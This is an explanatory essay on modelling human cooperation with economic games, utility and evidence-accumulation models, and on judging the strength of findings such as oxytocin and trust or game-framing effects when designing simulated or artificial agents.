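# Modelling cooperation on human biology: context, empathy and restraint of self-interest

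## What a model of human cooperation has to explain

Human cooperation is behaviour in which a person gives something up so that others gain. It ranges from sharing food to paying taxes honestly. Material self-interest alone cannot explain it, because people also cooperate when acting selfishly would benefit them more. Zoh, Chang and Crockett (2021) point out in *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation* that people even make sacrifices for strangers they will never meet again. Economists have studied this behaviour with games that people play for real money, and psychologists and neuroscientists have adopted the same games to study what happens in players' minds and brains.

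Three components recur in the explanations. People pick up context cues, which are anything in a situation that indicates what kind of interaction it is or what the other person deserves or needs. They care, to differing degrees, about what happens to others (the word "empathy" covers several distinct capacities here). They also restrain their self-interest, although psychologists dispute whether this takes deliberate effort or whether people's quick response is to cooperate and they act selfishly after thinking it over.

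### The games

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person gains by being selfish, but all do worse if everyone is. The smallest example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect, and their choices fix what each earns (the row player's payoff comes first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
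| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both players reason this way, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) give the general conditions in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*. T is the temptation payoff (5 here), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the payoff for mutual defection (1) and S is the lone cooperator's payoff (0). The game requires T > R > P > S, and also 2R > T + S (here, 6 > 5), so that mutual cooperation yields the largest total.

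The public goods game extends the conflict to a group. Suppose four people hold 10 units each and decide how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and splits equally among all four. The giver gets back only half of each unit given. If everyone gives everything, each ends with 20. If one person keeps their 10 while the others give everything, this free-rider ends with 25 and the others with 15. If nobody gives, all stay at 10. Experimenters often choose a lower multiplier. *The determinants of trust*, a study of six countries, used groups of four with 10 units each and a multiplier of 1.6, so a giver got back 0.4 of each unit.

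Two simpler games help to separate motives. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money with a recipient who has no say. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it, and rejection leaves both with nothing. A selfish dictator would give nothing, and a selfish responder would accept any positive amount. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) reports that dictators typically give about 20% of the sum and responders end up with roughly 40%.

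Researchers usually have people play such games once and anonymously, so that neither reputation nor the hope of a returned favour can explain generosity. Fehr and Charness acknowledge that this control may also remove things that matter in real social relations.

### What people do in them

People cooperate even under those conditions. In the second of their two main experiments, Gächter and colleagues recruited 1,609 people online, and each played a single prisoner's dilemma with one of eight sets of payoffs. Between 47% and 64% cooperated, depending on the payoffs. A model of purely selfish players predicts that nobody would cooperate in any of the eight versions. Cooperation was higher when mutual cooperation earned much more than mutual defection. The temptation to defect had no detectable effect in this experiment, but it did have an effect in an earlier one, where each participant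 played all eight versions in turn. The influence of the payoffs therefore depends on what players can compare them with.

Much of this cooperation is conditional, meaning that people cooperate only when they expect others to. Experimenters measure this tendency by asking each player how much they would contribute at each average contribution by the others, from 0 to 10, and then taking the slope of the answers. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications of this design, with more than 7,000 individual observations. Conditional cooperation was the predominant pattern, free-riding was frequent, and people who gave a fair amount regardless of the others were very rare. Some of the conditional pattern may be due to confusion, since people produce a similar one when they play against computers and nobody else benefits from what they give. In the prisoner's dilemma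 experiment of Gächter and colleagues, which used eight versions of the game, believing that the other player would cooperate also correlated with cooperating oneself, at 0.48 among students and 0.41 among online workers. This doesn't show that the belief came first, because someone who already means to cooperate may expect the same of others.

People also differ a great deal from one another. Fehr and Charness compare studies that sorted participants by how they divided money across many choices. In the student samples, 29% to 58% of participants were selfish, compared with 5% to 20% in broad samples of the population. Inequity aversion (a dislike of ending up behind or ahead of others) was far more common in the broad samples. A model fitted to students will therefore contain too many selfish people. Cooperation also varies between countries. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across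 42 nations around the world* (2021), with 18,411 participants, reports average cooperation of about 36% in China and 49% in Bolivia. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (2017), with more than 7,000 people from Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States, found that a person's cooperativeness was stable across settings and over time.

The same person may look generous in one situation and selfish in another. Dictators keep more when they have earned the money or won their role in a quiz. Responders who would reject a low offer in the ordinary ultimatum game accept one when several responders compete for it. In public goods games with a known last round, contributions in that round are often extremely low. Fehr and Charness regard this variation as the puzzle that simple models of altruism fail to solve, since a fixed concern for others should show up in every situation. A model has to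 explain how a person's behaviour changes between situations while their dispositions stay the same.

### Writing motives as numbers

The usual starting point is to give each option a value that adds up several considerations:

V = w_self × (own payoff) + w_other × (other's payoff) + w_fair × (fairness)

The weights w describe the person, or the person in a given situation. Fairness is usually minus the gap between the two payoffs, so an equal split scores zero and any other split scores less. Bas, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *A neurocomputational account of the link between social perception and social action*, used this form for a giving task. On each trial a participant could accept a proposal, say $13 for themselves and $35 for a partner, or fall back on $20 each. Compared with the fallback, this proposal costs the participant $7, brings the partner $15 and opens a gap of $22. With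 illustrative weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.1, its value is −7 + 9 − 2.2 = −0.2, and the participant narrowly prefers to refuse. If the weight on the partner rises to 0.8, perhaps because the partner seems deserving, the value becomes +2.8. In Bas and colleagues' model, what a participant knows about the partner changes the weights but not the formula.

When the outcome depends on what someone else will do, the model also needs probabilities. *How neurons, norms, and institutions shape group cooperation* (Van Bavel, Pärnamets and colleagues, 2022) describes the value of cooperating as a product of possible outcomes, estimates of how likely they are, and social preferences, meaning how much the person cares about their own and others' results. A social norm can change all of these, for example by making punishment more likely or changing what people want.

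Dropping the fairness term and making the other two weights sum to one leaves a single number, the caring weight λ:

U = (1 − λ) × (own payoff) + λ × (other's payoff)

At λ = 0 the agent is selfish, and at λ = 1 it values only the other's payoff. The formula is convenient, but it can produce the opposite of conditional cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − λ), so the agent cooperates if λ exceeds 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5λ and defecting is worth 1, so the agent cooperates if λ exceeds 0.2. An agent with λ = 0.3 would therefore cooperate with defectors and exploit cooperators. In groups, the model must also specify whether "the other's payoff" means the sum or the average of the other players' payoffs. In the four-person public goods game, the agent gives if λ is above 0.25 under the sum but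 only if it is above 0.5 under the average, so two models with the same λ can behave quite differently.

Inequity aversion does better on this point. In the version that Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), proposed for two players, person i with payoff x_i, facing person j with payoff x_j, has the utility

U_i = x_i − α × max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β × max(x_i − x_j, 0)

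With two players, only one penalty applies at a time, α when i is behind and β when i is ahead. With more players, the model adds up the gaps between i and each of the others and divides by the number of others. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead (β ≤ α) and that β lies between 0 and 1. A person with β = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At β = 1, the person would throw a dollar away just to reduce the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider implausible. They set no upper limit on α. Someone with α = 4 would give up a dollar to make a better-off opponent lose $1.25.

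In the same prisoner's dilemma, defecting on a cooperator is now worth 5 − 5β, so a player with β above 0.4 prefers to cooperate. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −5α and defecting is worth 1, so nobody cooperates. This reproduces the conditional pattern, but the pattern can be fragile. With α and β both at 0.6, a player cooperates only if the other is more than 80% likely to cooperate. The formula also covers the ultimatum game. A responder with α = 1 rejects any offer below a third of the money, because the envy outweighs the gain.

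Inequity aversion is closely related to the caring weight. Rearranging the formula shows that a person behaves as if λ were β when ahead and −α when behind. The value −α lies outside the 0-to-1 range and means that the person will pay to hurt the other. (Fehr and Charness write α with the opposite sign, which can cause errors when published values are copied into code.) *A unified neural account of contextual and individual differences in altruism* (2023) gives some direct support for weights that shift in this way, since participants responded less to changes in their own payoff when they had more money than the other person.

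Fehr and Charness report a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi of 297 estimates from 41 articles, which put the formula's average α at 0.53 and average β at 0.33. In one of the games of Gächter and colleagues, with payoffs of 800, 500, 400 and 180, even a player who is sure that the other will cooperate needs a β above 0.48 to cooperate. The formula therefore predicts that the average person will defect, but 56% of the participants cooperated. Variation around the average must explain part of this difference, and other motives probably play a role too. In experiments that Fehr and Charness review, Charness and Rabin gave students a choice between 400 for each player and a split of 375 for themselves and 750 for the other. Half chose the second option, which is hard to explain if people dislike being behind. Later work found that economics students care less about equality than other people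 do, so this objection may be weaker for other groups. Fehr and Charness also warn that a model that reconciles the known facts is not necessarily correct.

### From a value to a choice

A value alone does not say how long a person will hesitate, or why the same person answers the same question differently on two occasions. The evidence accumulation model, also called the drift diffusion model, adds both. At each moment the decider takes a noisy sample of the value and adds it to a running total:

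E(t + 1) = E(t) + V + noise

The person accepts when the total reaches an upper threshold and refuses when it reaches a lower one. The average step, V, is the drift. The total may start nearer to one threshold, which represents an initial leaning. A higher threshold represents more caution, because reaching it takes more evidence. The model also includes some time for seeing the options and pressing the button.

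Suppose the thresholds are at +1 and −1, the process starts midway between them, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 per unit of time, with steps small enough to treat the process as continuous. With a drift of 0, the person accepts half the time. With a drift of 2, the person accepts in 98% of cases and takes about half as long. With a drift of 0.5, the person accepts in 73% of cases, and doubling the thresholds raises this to 88% but more than triples the average time. Slow answers can therefore come from a close decision or from caution, and choices and response times together help to tell the two apart.

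The model has done well on giving decisions. In *A Common Mechanism Underlying Food Choice and Social Decisions* (2015), its average error in one dictator task was about 3% for choices and about 6% for response times. It also combines easily with Fehr and Schmidt's formula. *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* (2018) used the formula to estimate each person's β and fitted an accumulation model whose drift depended on the payoffs. Neither tool is specific to cooperation. *Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations* (2018) used one model of this type for both giving, with weights on self, other and fairness, and food choice, with weights on taste and health. This makes the model parsimonious, but it also means that a good fit is only weak evidence on whether people have a separate mechanism for social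 decisions.

### Evidence from the brain

Brain imaging, most often functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), shows which regions become more active while a person makes a choice, but not whether the choice depends on them. Brain stimulation changes a region's activity from outside, usually with magnetic pulses or weak currents, which can show that the region influences behaviour. Lesion studies compare people with damage in different places and can show that a behaviour depends on a region, although natural damage usually crosses anatomical borders and there are few patients.

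### What the model is for, and how much biology it copies

People build models of cooperation for at least three purposes. A scientist who wants to explain people needs parameters that correspond to something in the person that carries over to new situations. Bas and colleagues tested for this and found that how sharply participants distinguished deserving from undeserving people in photographs predicted how far they favoured deserving partners in the giving task, on average 303 days later. Only 25 people provided usable data in both tasks, so the result needs repeating. Someone who wants to simulate people, for instance to try out a policy on an artificial population, needs the right spread of behaviour, including free-riders, but not necessarily the right mechanism. A designer of artificial agents needs them to cooperate well, whether or not they work the way people do.

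A designer can borrow from biology at different levels. They may take only the problem that human cooperation solves, such as how to get the benefits of working together without being exploited. They may instead copy the algorithm, for example a weighted sum that feeds an accumulator, or the neural machinery, with separate parts for separate brain regions. In Van Bavel and colleagues' account, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the front of the brain, computes value, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, higher up and to the side, adjusts it to goals. Copying the machinery requires the strongest evidence. Zoh and colleagues note that fMRI is too coarse to settle whether the same neurons compute value in social and non-social decisions, so imaging cannot justify either building a dedicated "social" module or leaving one out.

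A model of cooperation that works in simulation can still fail as an account of people. Several earlier learning agents had a concern for others built into their objective and read the other agents' rewards directly. People can't do this, because nobody can see how rewarding an experience is for someone else, and *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) adds that such a signal rarely exists outside simulation. The paper's own agents learn to predict their own rewards and apply the prediction to what they see others do, which is closer to the human situation. A designer may also not want everything that a faithful simulation of people requires. Such a simulation needs α, the weight on an agent's dislike of being behind, because without it the responders in an ultimatum game never reject an insulting offer. A designer might set α to zero to stop agents destroying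 value out of envy, but in these simulated worlds the same dislike also gives agents a reason to punish others for taking too much.

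## Deciding which findings are strong enough to build on

Each part of a model of cooperation rests on some finding about people, and these findings differ a great deal in quality. Several well-known ones come from small experiments that later, larger experiments contradicted. Running the model does not expose the mistake, because a simulation with a false mechanism in it runs as smoothly as any other. The modeller therefore has to check the finding first, and six questions cover most of the work:

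1. What did the researchers measure, and how close is it to what the model needs?
2. Did they change something and see behaviour change, or did they only observe a correlation?
3. How many people took part, and how large was the effect?
4. Have other teams found the same thing?
5. Who were the participants?
6. Did the game measure cooperation at all?

### Correlation and cause

A correlation is weak evidence for a mechanism, because something else may produce it. *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations* (2024) gives an example from the trust game, in which an investor decides how much money to send to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies it (usually by three), and the trustee decides how much to send back. Among roughly 1,000 young adults, those with more testosterone in their hair were less likely to trust the other player. The p-value, which is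 the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no association, was 0.009. After adjustment for body mass, hormonal contraception, hair colour and a few other variables, it rose to 0.112, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. A testosterone term fitted to the first result might have captured the effect of one of those other variables instead.

Random assignment deals with this problem, provided that nobody in the room knows who received which treatment. *Does Oxytocin Increase Trust in Humans?* (Nave, Camerer and McCullough, 2015) describes an experiment in which 60 people received a nasal spray of either the hormone oxytocin or a placebo. They then answered intimate questions and handed in their answers in an envelope that they could seal and tape. Only 7% of the oxytocin group did both, compared with 80% of the placebo group. But the experimenter knew who had received oxytocin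 and may have unintentionally influenced the participants. When the original researchers repeated the experiment twice with an experimenter who didn't know, the effect disappeared.

### Reverse inference

Activity in a brain region usually does not prove that a particular mental process took place. Inferring the process from the activity is called reverse inference, and Russell Poldrack examined it in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). For example, researchers often link the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the side of the front of the brain, to self-control. If it becomes more active when people give money away, a reverse inference would be that they are restraining a selfish impulse. Imaging experiments usually show that a region becomes active when people perform a certain process. The process can be inferred with certainty from the activity only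 if nothing else activates the region, and most regions respond to many tasks.

Poldrack did not dismiss such inferences altogether. He treated them as a matter of probability, which Bayes' rule can express:

P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / P(activity)

Suppose self-control is as likely as not to be involved in giving, so P(process) is 0.5. If the region is active in 40% of tasks that need self-control and 30% of tasks that don't, P(activity) is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35. Given this activity, the probability that self-control was involved is (0.5 × 0.4) / 0.35, or 57%, only seven points higher than before the scan. If the region were active in just 5% of tasks that don't need self-control, the same scan would raise the estimate to 89%.

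Poldrack also did the calculation with real data from a database of published imaging results. Broca's area, which textbooks describe as a language region, was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language and in 199 of 2,353 that did not. If the probability that language was involved starts at 50%, activity in Broca's area raises it to 69%. This is a modest increase for one of the best-known pairings of a region with a function. The figure also depends on how the database sorts tasks and how large an area counts as the region, so a narrower region or a better-defined process could allow a stronger inference.

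Poldrack advised using reverse inference to generate hypotheses, then testing them in further experiments. Activity in a brain region is therefore not enough reason for a modeller to add a component. Researchers have interpreted prefrontal activity during giving in more than one way, and each interpretation would lead to a different model.

### Why small samples exaggerate

Small studies often miss real effects. The effects they do find tend to look too large, because a small study reaches statistical significance only when chance has pushed the result upwards. Researchers often express the difference between two groups as Cohen's d, the gap between the group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Suppose a treatment has a true effect of d = 0.2 and many teams test it, each with 29 people per group. A team gets p < 0.05 only if it observes a d of at least 0.53, more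 than double the true effect. About one team in nine will get a significant result in the right direction, and those teams will report an average d of about 0.65. If journals publish mainly significant results, a modeller who copies the published figure will make the mechanism about three times too strong.

Brain studies are especially prone to low statistical power. In *Power failure*, Button, Ioannidis and colleagues (2013) examined 49 neuroscience meta-analyses and estimated each included study's power, meaning its chance of detecting an effect of the size the meta-analysis had found. The median was 21%, and for studies of brain volume it was 8%.

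In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) used data from about 50,000 people to measure how strongly differences between people's brains correlate with differences in their thinking and mental health. The median correlation was about 0.01, and the largest that replicated was 0.16. The typical study in this field had about 25 participants, and at that size chance alone can shift a correlation by about 0.5 in either direction. A claim that generous people's brains differ from other people's in a particular region therefore needs a very large sample. Comparisons of the same person's brain in two conditions can be reliable with far fewer people, because each person serves as their own control.

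A modeller can guard against exaggerated effects by taking effect sizes from registered reports where they exist. For a registered report, a journal reviews and accepts the study's plan before the results are known, so null results get published too. Where there is only a small original study, it is safer to assume a smaller effect than the one reported and to run the model with a range of effect sizes that includes zero.

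### A worked case: oxytocin and trust

Oxytocin plays a part in maternal care and pair bonding in other mammals, so it is an attractive candidate for a biological "trust" setting in an artificial agent. The idea goes back to *Oxytocin increases trust in humans* (Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues, 2005). In that study, 58 investors, all male students in Zurich, received a spray of either oxytocin or a placebo and then played the trust game with 12 units each. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who had received which. Investors given oxytocin sent 9.6 units on average, and those given the placebo sent 8.1. In a second experiment, a random device replaced the trustee, with the same chances of gain and loss, and oxytocin made no difference. This was a good control because sending money in the trust game also requires a willingness to take risks.

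The study is strong on cause and choice of game but weak on sample size, with only 29 investors in each group. The p-value was 0.029 in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and would be about 0.058 in a two-sided test. The effect in the trust game corresponds to a d of about 0.5, but a small study of a much weaker effect could also produce that estimate by chance.

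Even if accepted, the result did not show which parameter a modeller should change. If oxytocin raised the caring weight λ, trustees who received it should have sent more money back, but they did not. If it made people more optimistic about others, investors who received it should have expected larger returns, but their expectations hardly differed. Kosfeld and colleagues suggested that oxytocin weakens betrayal aversion, a dislike of being let down by another person beyond the dislike of losing money. They inferred this mainly by ruling out other explanations and did not measure betrayal aversion directly.

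Replications were disappointing. Nave and colleagues combined the original experiment with six later ones, 481 people in all, and found that oxytocin had an average effect on trust of d = 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.124 to 0.278. They calculated that a single study would need more than 400 participants to detect even an effect at the top of that range. In one of the six, oxytocin had its largest effect when people played against a computer, which suggests that it changed risk-taking more than trust.

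The measurements were also unreliable. It was unclear how much oxytocin from the nasal spray reaches the brain. Nave and colleagues knew of only one experiment that had found raised oxytocin in human spinal fluid after a nasal dose, and it had treated three people, with one control. Two studies that correlated trust with oxytocin in the blood had skipped a purification step, and their readings were ten to a hundred times too high.

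Defenders of the original result could reply that the later experiments had changed its design. The Zurich participants had sat together and been free to talk before the game, and oxytocin might need some social contact to work. *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust* (Declerck, Boone and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 677 men in Germany and Belgium. Some met in groups of eight beforehand, and others stayed in private cubicles throughout. The study had a better than 95% chance of detecting an effect of the size the researchers were looking for. Oxytocin changed the average transfer by about −0.1 units among the men who had met and about +0.5 among those who had not, and neither change differed reliably from zero. The data were between 11 and 21 times more probable if oxytocin and social contact had no joint effect than if they had the predicted one.

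The meeting was a context cue that was supposed to help, but it did not work as planned and may have had the opposite effect. *Oxytocin and Trust*, an article by the same researchers about the study, reports that participants felt less connected to one another after sitting together than when they had never met.

One result in the replication looked more promising. Among men who had scored low on a trust questionnaire two weeks earlier, and who had met nobody, oxytocin raised transfers by 1.3 units, from a baseline of about 7 (p = 0.039). Nobody had predicted this, and anyone who searches enough subgroups will find an effect by chance, so the researchers said it needed confirmation. Vogt, Bengart and colleagues, in *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust* (2026), therefore registered the hypothesis in advance and recruited 359 low-trusting men, who played in complete anonymity.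 Those who received oxytocin sent about 15% more. Adding 219 low-trusting men from an earlier sample gave 16.9%, but the 15% is the cleaner estimate because it uses only data collected after the team had fixed the hypothesis.

This is much better evidence than the 2005 study, though it has not settled the matter. Kroll, Schruers and colleagues ran a registered replication with 211 people (*Absence of a meaningful effect of intranasal oxytocin on trusting behavior*) and pooled it with data on 321 of Declerck and colleagues' participants. They found no general effect, and no sign that oxytocin worked better in people with low baseline trust. Their own sample has fewer low-trusting people than Vogt and colleagues' sample, so it is a weaker test of the low-trust effect. However, the economist Ernst Fehr is an author of the original study, the 2020 replication and the 2026 experiment, and no team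 without him has yet confirmed that effect.

The effect may also not extend to women. A 2025 working-paper version of the new study was titled *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust*, and the published title replaced "humans" with "men". *The impact of oxytocin on emotion recognition and trust* (2024) reports no general effect in young women, and in one experiment that Nave and colleagues review, women became less trusting.

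An "oxytocin parameter" coded in 2005 to make every agent send 17% more when turned up would have been wrong, because the effect is absent or very small in people generally. Where it does appear, it depends on how trusting the person already is and probably on the situation. The parameter would also have had no clear meaning, since nobody knows what the hormone changes. In the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* (2026), Fehr suggests that oxytocin may strengthen the expectation that others will cooperate or reduce the fear of being cheated. The first explanation fits poorly with the 2005 data, in which expectations did not change.

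The modeller would also have overlooked a person's general disposition to trust, which would have been easier to measure and a better predictor. In the data of Declerck and colleagues, men who scored one standard deviation higher on the trust questionnaire sent 1.2 units more, over twice the estimated effect of oxytocin even in the anonymous condition.

New findings of the same type keep appearing. *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment with 54 men in which oxytocin's effect depended on childhood adversity. This may be true, but the low-trust result of 2020 came from a far larger sample and still needed a dedicated experiment.

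### When apparent cooperation is confusion

The trust game at least had a control for risk, but public goods games often lack a comparable control for misunderstanding. A player who doesn't realise that keeping the money pays best may contribute hoping to earn more, and the experimenter will record this as cooperation.

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016), tested whether confusion could produce apparent conditional cooperation by having people play with computers. The participants took the usual test for conditional cooperation, but their contributions could not benefit anyone else. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, about 50% were still classified as conditional cooperators, close to the share in games between humans. The conditional cooperators were also more likely than the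 free-riders to misunderstand the game, although everyone had answered control questions about the rules.

In *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester (2014) failed to replicate an earlier finding that time pressure increases cooperation. They used a four-person game in which each player had 40 cents and the experimenter doubled the pot. Averaged over their conditions, people gave about 20 cents when the other three players were human and about 22 cents when they were computers that contributed at random. Afterwards the researchers asked what each player would earn if all four gave 10 cents. The correct answer is 50 cents, made up of the 30 kept and 20 from the pot. Only 10% got it right, and another 33% answered 20, leaving out the 30 cents kept.

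A modeller who estimates λ from the contributions to humans would conclude that many people have a λ above 0.25, the level at which giving starts in this game if λ applies to the sum of the others' payoffs. Using the same method on the contributions to computers, the modeller would conclude that people care about computers too.

Watching how people change their behaviour over repeated rounds doesn't solve the problem either. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* points out that generous groups also earn more, so a player who copies generous groupmates may be returning their generosity or trying to earn more.

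There is good evidence that cooperation in public goods games is not just confusion. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave participants more training and checked whether they knew which choice would earn them the most. Participants then contributed significantly more with humans than with computers, and the mix of behavioural types also differed. When experimenters vary the returns, conditional cooperators match others' contributions only if doing so makes the group better off overall, which is hard to explain as confusion.

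Giving to a computer is also an imperfect measure of misunderstanding, since people may share out of habit even where it serves no purpose. Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester found similar contributions when they looked only at the 43% who had answered their question at least partly correctly. This suggests that poor arithmetic alone doesn't explain giving to computers, although someone can do the arithmetic and still not see which choice pays best.

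Confusion therefore probably explains some of the contributions in public goods games, and how much it explains depends on the instructions. Data from experiments with a computer condition are preferable, because social motives can be estimated from the difference between contributions made with human partners and with computers. Without such data, the model should account for mistakes separately, or the estimate of λ will include their effect.

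### Beyond students in rich countries

Most of the classic experiments used students in wealthy countries, who are more often selfish in these games than other people in the same countries. Differences between societies can be even larger. *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports results from the ultimatum game and similar games in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and small farmers. Average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from about a quarter of the money to more than half, whereas students usually offer between 40% and 50%. In some of the societies, people hardly ever rejected a low offer. The Au and the Gnau, two groups in Papua New Guinea, often rejected offers of more than half.

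No society in the study fitted the purely selfish model, so this basic finding generalises, but the numbers do not. An inequity-averse responder never rejects an offer slightly above half unless β is greater than 1, which Fehr and Schmidt rule out. The Au and Gnau rejections of such offers therefore need a different explanation, and Henrich and colleagues point to local customs in which accepting a large gift creates an obligation. Offers were more generous in societies where people traded more in markets and where daily work depended more on cooperation. Individual characteristics such as age, sex and wealth did not consistently predict behaviour.

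The same mechanism can also have different effects in different places. *Antisocial punishment across societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports a public goods game played by students in 16 cities, including a version in which players could pay to reduce one another's earnings. In cities such as Boston and Copenhagen, players mostly punished free-riders, and contributions were high. In Athens and Muscat, among others, many players also punished people who had contributed more than themselves, and punishment increased cooperation much less. A designer who had seen only the Boston data might give agents the power to punish and expect them to cooperate more.

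All of these participants were students, so recruiting on a campus in another country is informative but doesn't replace broader samples. A modeller should fit parameters to the population the model is meant to represent, and should treat a mechanism as general only after it has worked in populations that differ in relevant ways.

### Evidence grades

The grades below turn the answers to the six questions into a decision about the model. Each grade applies to a specific claim, so one line of research, such as that on oxytocin, can receive several grades. If a finding falls between two grades, the lower one is safer, because adding a mechanism later is easier than noticing that one already in the model is false.

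| Grade | State of the evidence | What to do in the model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Independent teams find it in large samples and in varied populations | Require the model to reproduce it | Groups contain both cooperators and free-riders |
| **B** | It replicates well, but its cause or its size elsewhere is in dispute | Include it, refit it to the target population and test a rival explanation | Conditional cooperation in public goods games |
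| **C** | A large, preregistered experiment supports it, but independent confirmation is missing or mixed | Make it optional and compare results with and without it | Oxytocin and trust in low-trusting men who play anonymously |
| **D** | It rests on a small sample, an uncontrolled correlation, an unplanned subgroup analysis or a reverse inference | Keep it out and treat it as a hypothesis | Oxytocin and generosity after childhood adversity |
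| **E** | Large, well-designed tests fail to find it | Leave it out | Oxytocin as a general increase in trust |

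## Modelling how people read a social situation

### The same game under two names

Changing the name of a social dilemma can change how many people cooperate in it. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had American college students play a seven-round prisoner's dilemma called either the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game", with identical payoffs. Cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher in the Community Game. People who tried to predict the players' choices greatly underestimated the effect of the name. The players' reputations did not predict who cooperated.

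A model that gives each person a fixed caring weight λ and ignores the name would not predict this effect. But only 48 students took part, and each played all seven rounds with the same partner, so their choices were not independent.

Later results are mixed. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (Bernold and colleagues, 2023) lists eleven experiments with labels of this kind. Two larger prisoner's dilemma experiments found smaller effects in the same direction, 18.5 points with 448 people and 10.7 points with 204. A public goods game with 93 people found almost no difference, and a two-person game with 52 people found 8.9 points more cooperation under the label "Banker" than under "Community". The last result is weak evidence against the effect, because with 26 people per label, chance can produce a difference of about 27 points in either direction.

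Most of the null results come from experiments that compared a label with a neutral description, a smaller contrast than Community against Wall Street. Even a neutral description may not be free of context. Eriksson and Strimling (2014), in *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, found that what an unlabelled public goods game reminds people of can matter about as much as a label. The label effect is probably real in the two-person prisoner's dilemma, but the original 35-point difference is too large to build into a model.

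### Expectations or preferences?

A game's name might make people want to cooperate more, or it might change what they expect the other player to do. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *Social framing effects*, tested these explanations by removing the need to guess what the other player would choose. When both players chose at the same time, more of them cooperated in the "Community Game" than in the "Stock Market Game". The difference disappeared when only one player controlled her own choice, and also when the players moved in turn. A player who moves second already knows what the other has done, but the word "community" should still have influenced her if it created a desire to cooperate.

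Ellingsen and colleagues therefore regard labels as coordination devices. For example, the inequity-averse player described earlier cooperates only if they believe the other player is more than 80% likely to cooperate. If a label raises that estimate from 70% to 90%, the player switches from defecting to cooperating, while α and β stay the same. Two such players can settle on either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and the label helps them choose the same one.

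The same change in expectations has the opposite effect on an agent that has only a caring weight. The agent described earlier, with λ = 0.3, exploits cooperators, so it defects when a label makes cooperation seem more likely. A modeller who wants labels to increase cooperation by raising expectations of it also needs to give the agent a motive for conditional cooperation.

Dictator games provide another test, since the recipient makes no choice for the dictator to predict. In *Do people care about social context?*, Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) found no effect of social labels in three large dictator-game experiments. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) used a repeated game in which players moved in turn. Contributions were higher under the Wall Street label than under the Community label, a reversal that is easier to explain if labels are a coordination device than if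 "community" has a fixed meaning. The difference disappeared after the researchers controlled for what players expected of others and what they thought others expected of them. This statistical control is weaker evidence than a change of game, though, since intentions can also shape expectations.

Some wording does affect dictators. Chang, Chen and Krupka (2019), in *Rhetoric matters*, described a series of dictator games to participants either neutrally or in the language of taxation. The tax language made Democrats prefer more equal outcomes and made Republicans reluctant to redistribute. It also changed what participants considered appropriate. The results may differ because tax language brings to mind views on who should have the money, whereas "community" gives a dictator little guidance on how to divide it. If so, the lack of an effect in one set of dictator games does not show that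 context works only through expectations.

### How a first impression changes with experience

Bernold and colleagues also ran their own experiment, which separated expectations from preferences more directly. They gave 188 people in Zurich the same tasks under one of four names: "Game", "Community Game", "Wall Street Game" or "Environment Game". Participants first made a series of choices about dividing money between themselves and a stranger, which measured how much they cared about others. They then played one round of a public goods game in groups of four, with 20 points each, followed by a ten-round game with new group members every round. In both games they earned money for accurately predicting what the others would give.

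In the single game, the names made no detectable difference. Average contributions ranged from 10.5 to 11.9 points, and predictions were all close to 11. But over the ten rounds, participants gave an average of 11.2 points under the Community name and 7.4 under the Wall Street name. Most of this difference came from people who had been generous in the first task. Under the Community name they gave 76% of their points in the first round and 67% in the last, compared with 49% and 29% under the Wall Street name.

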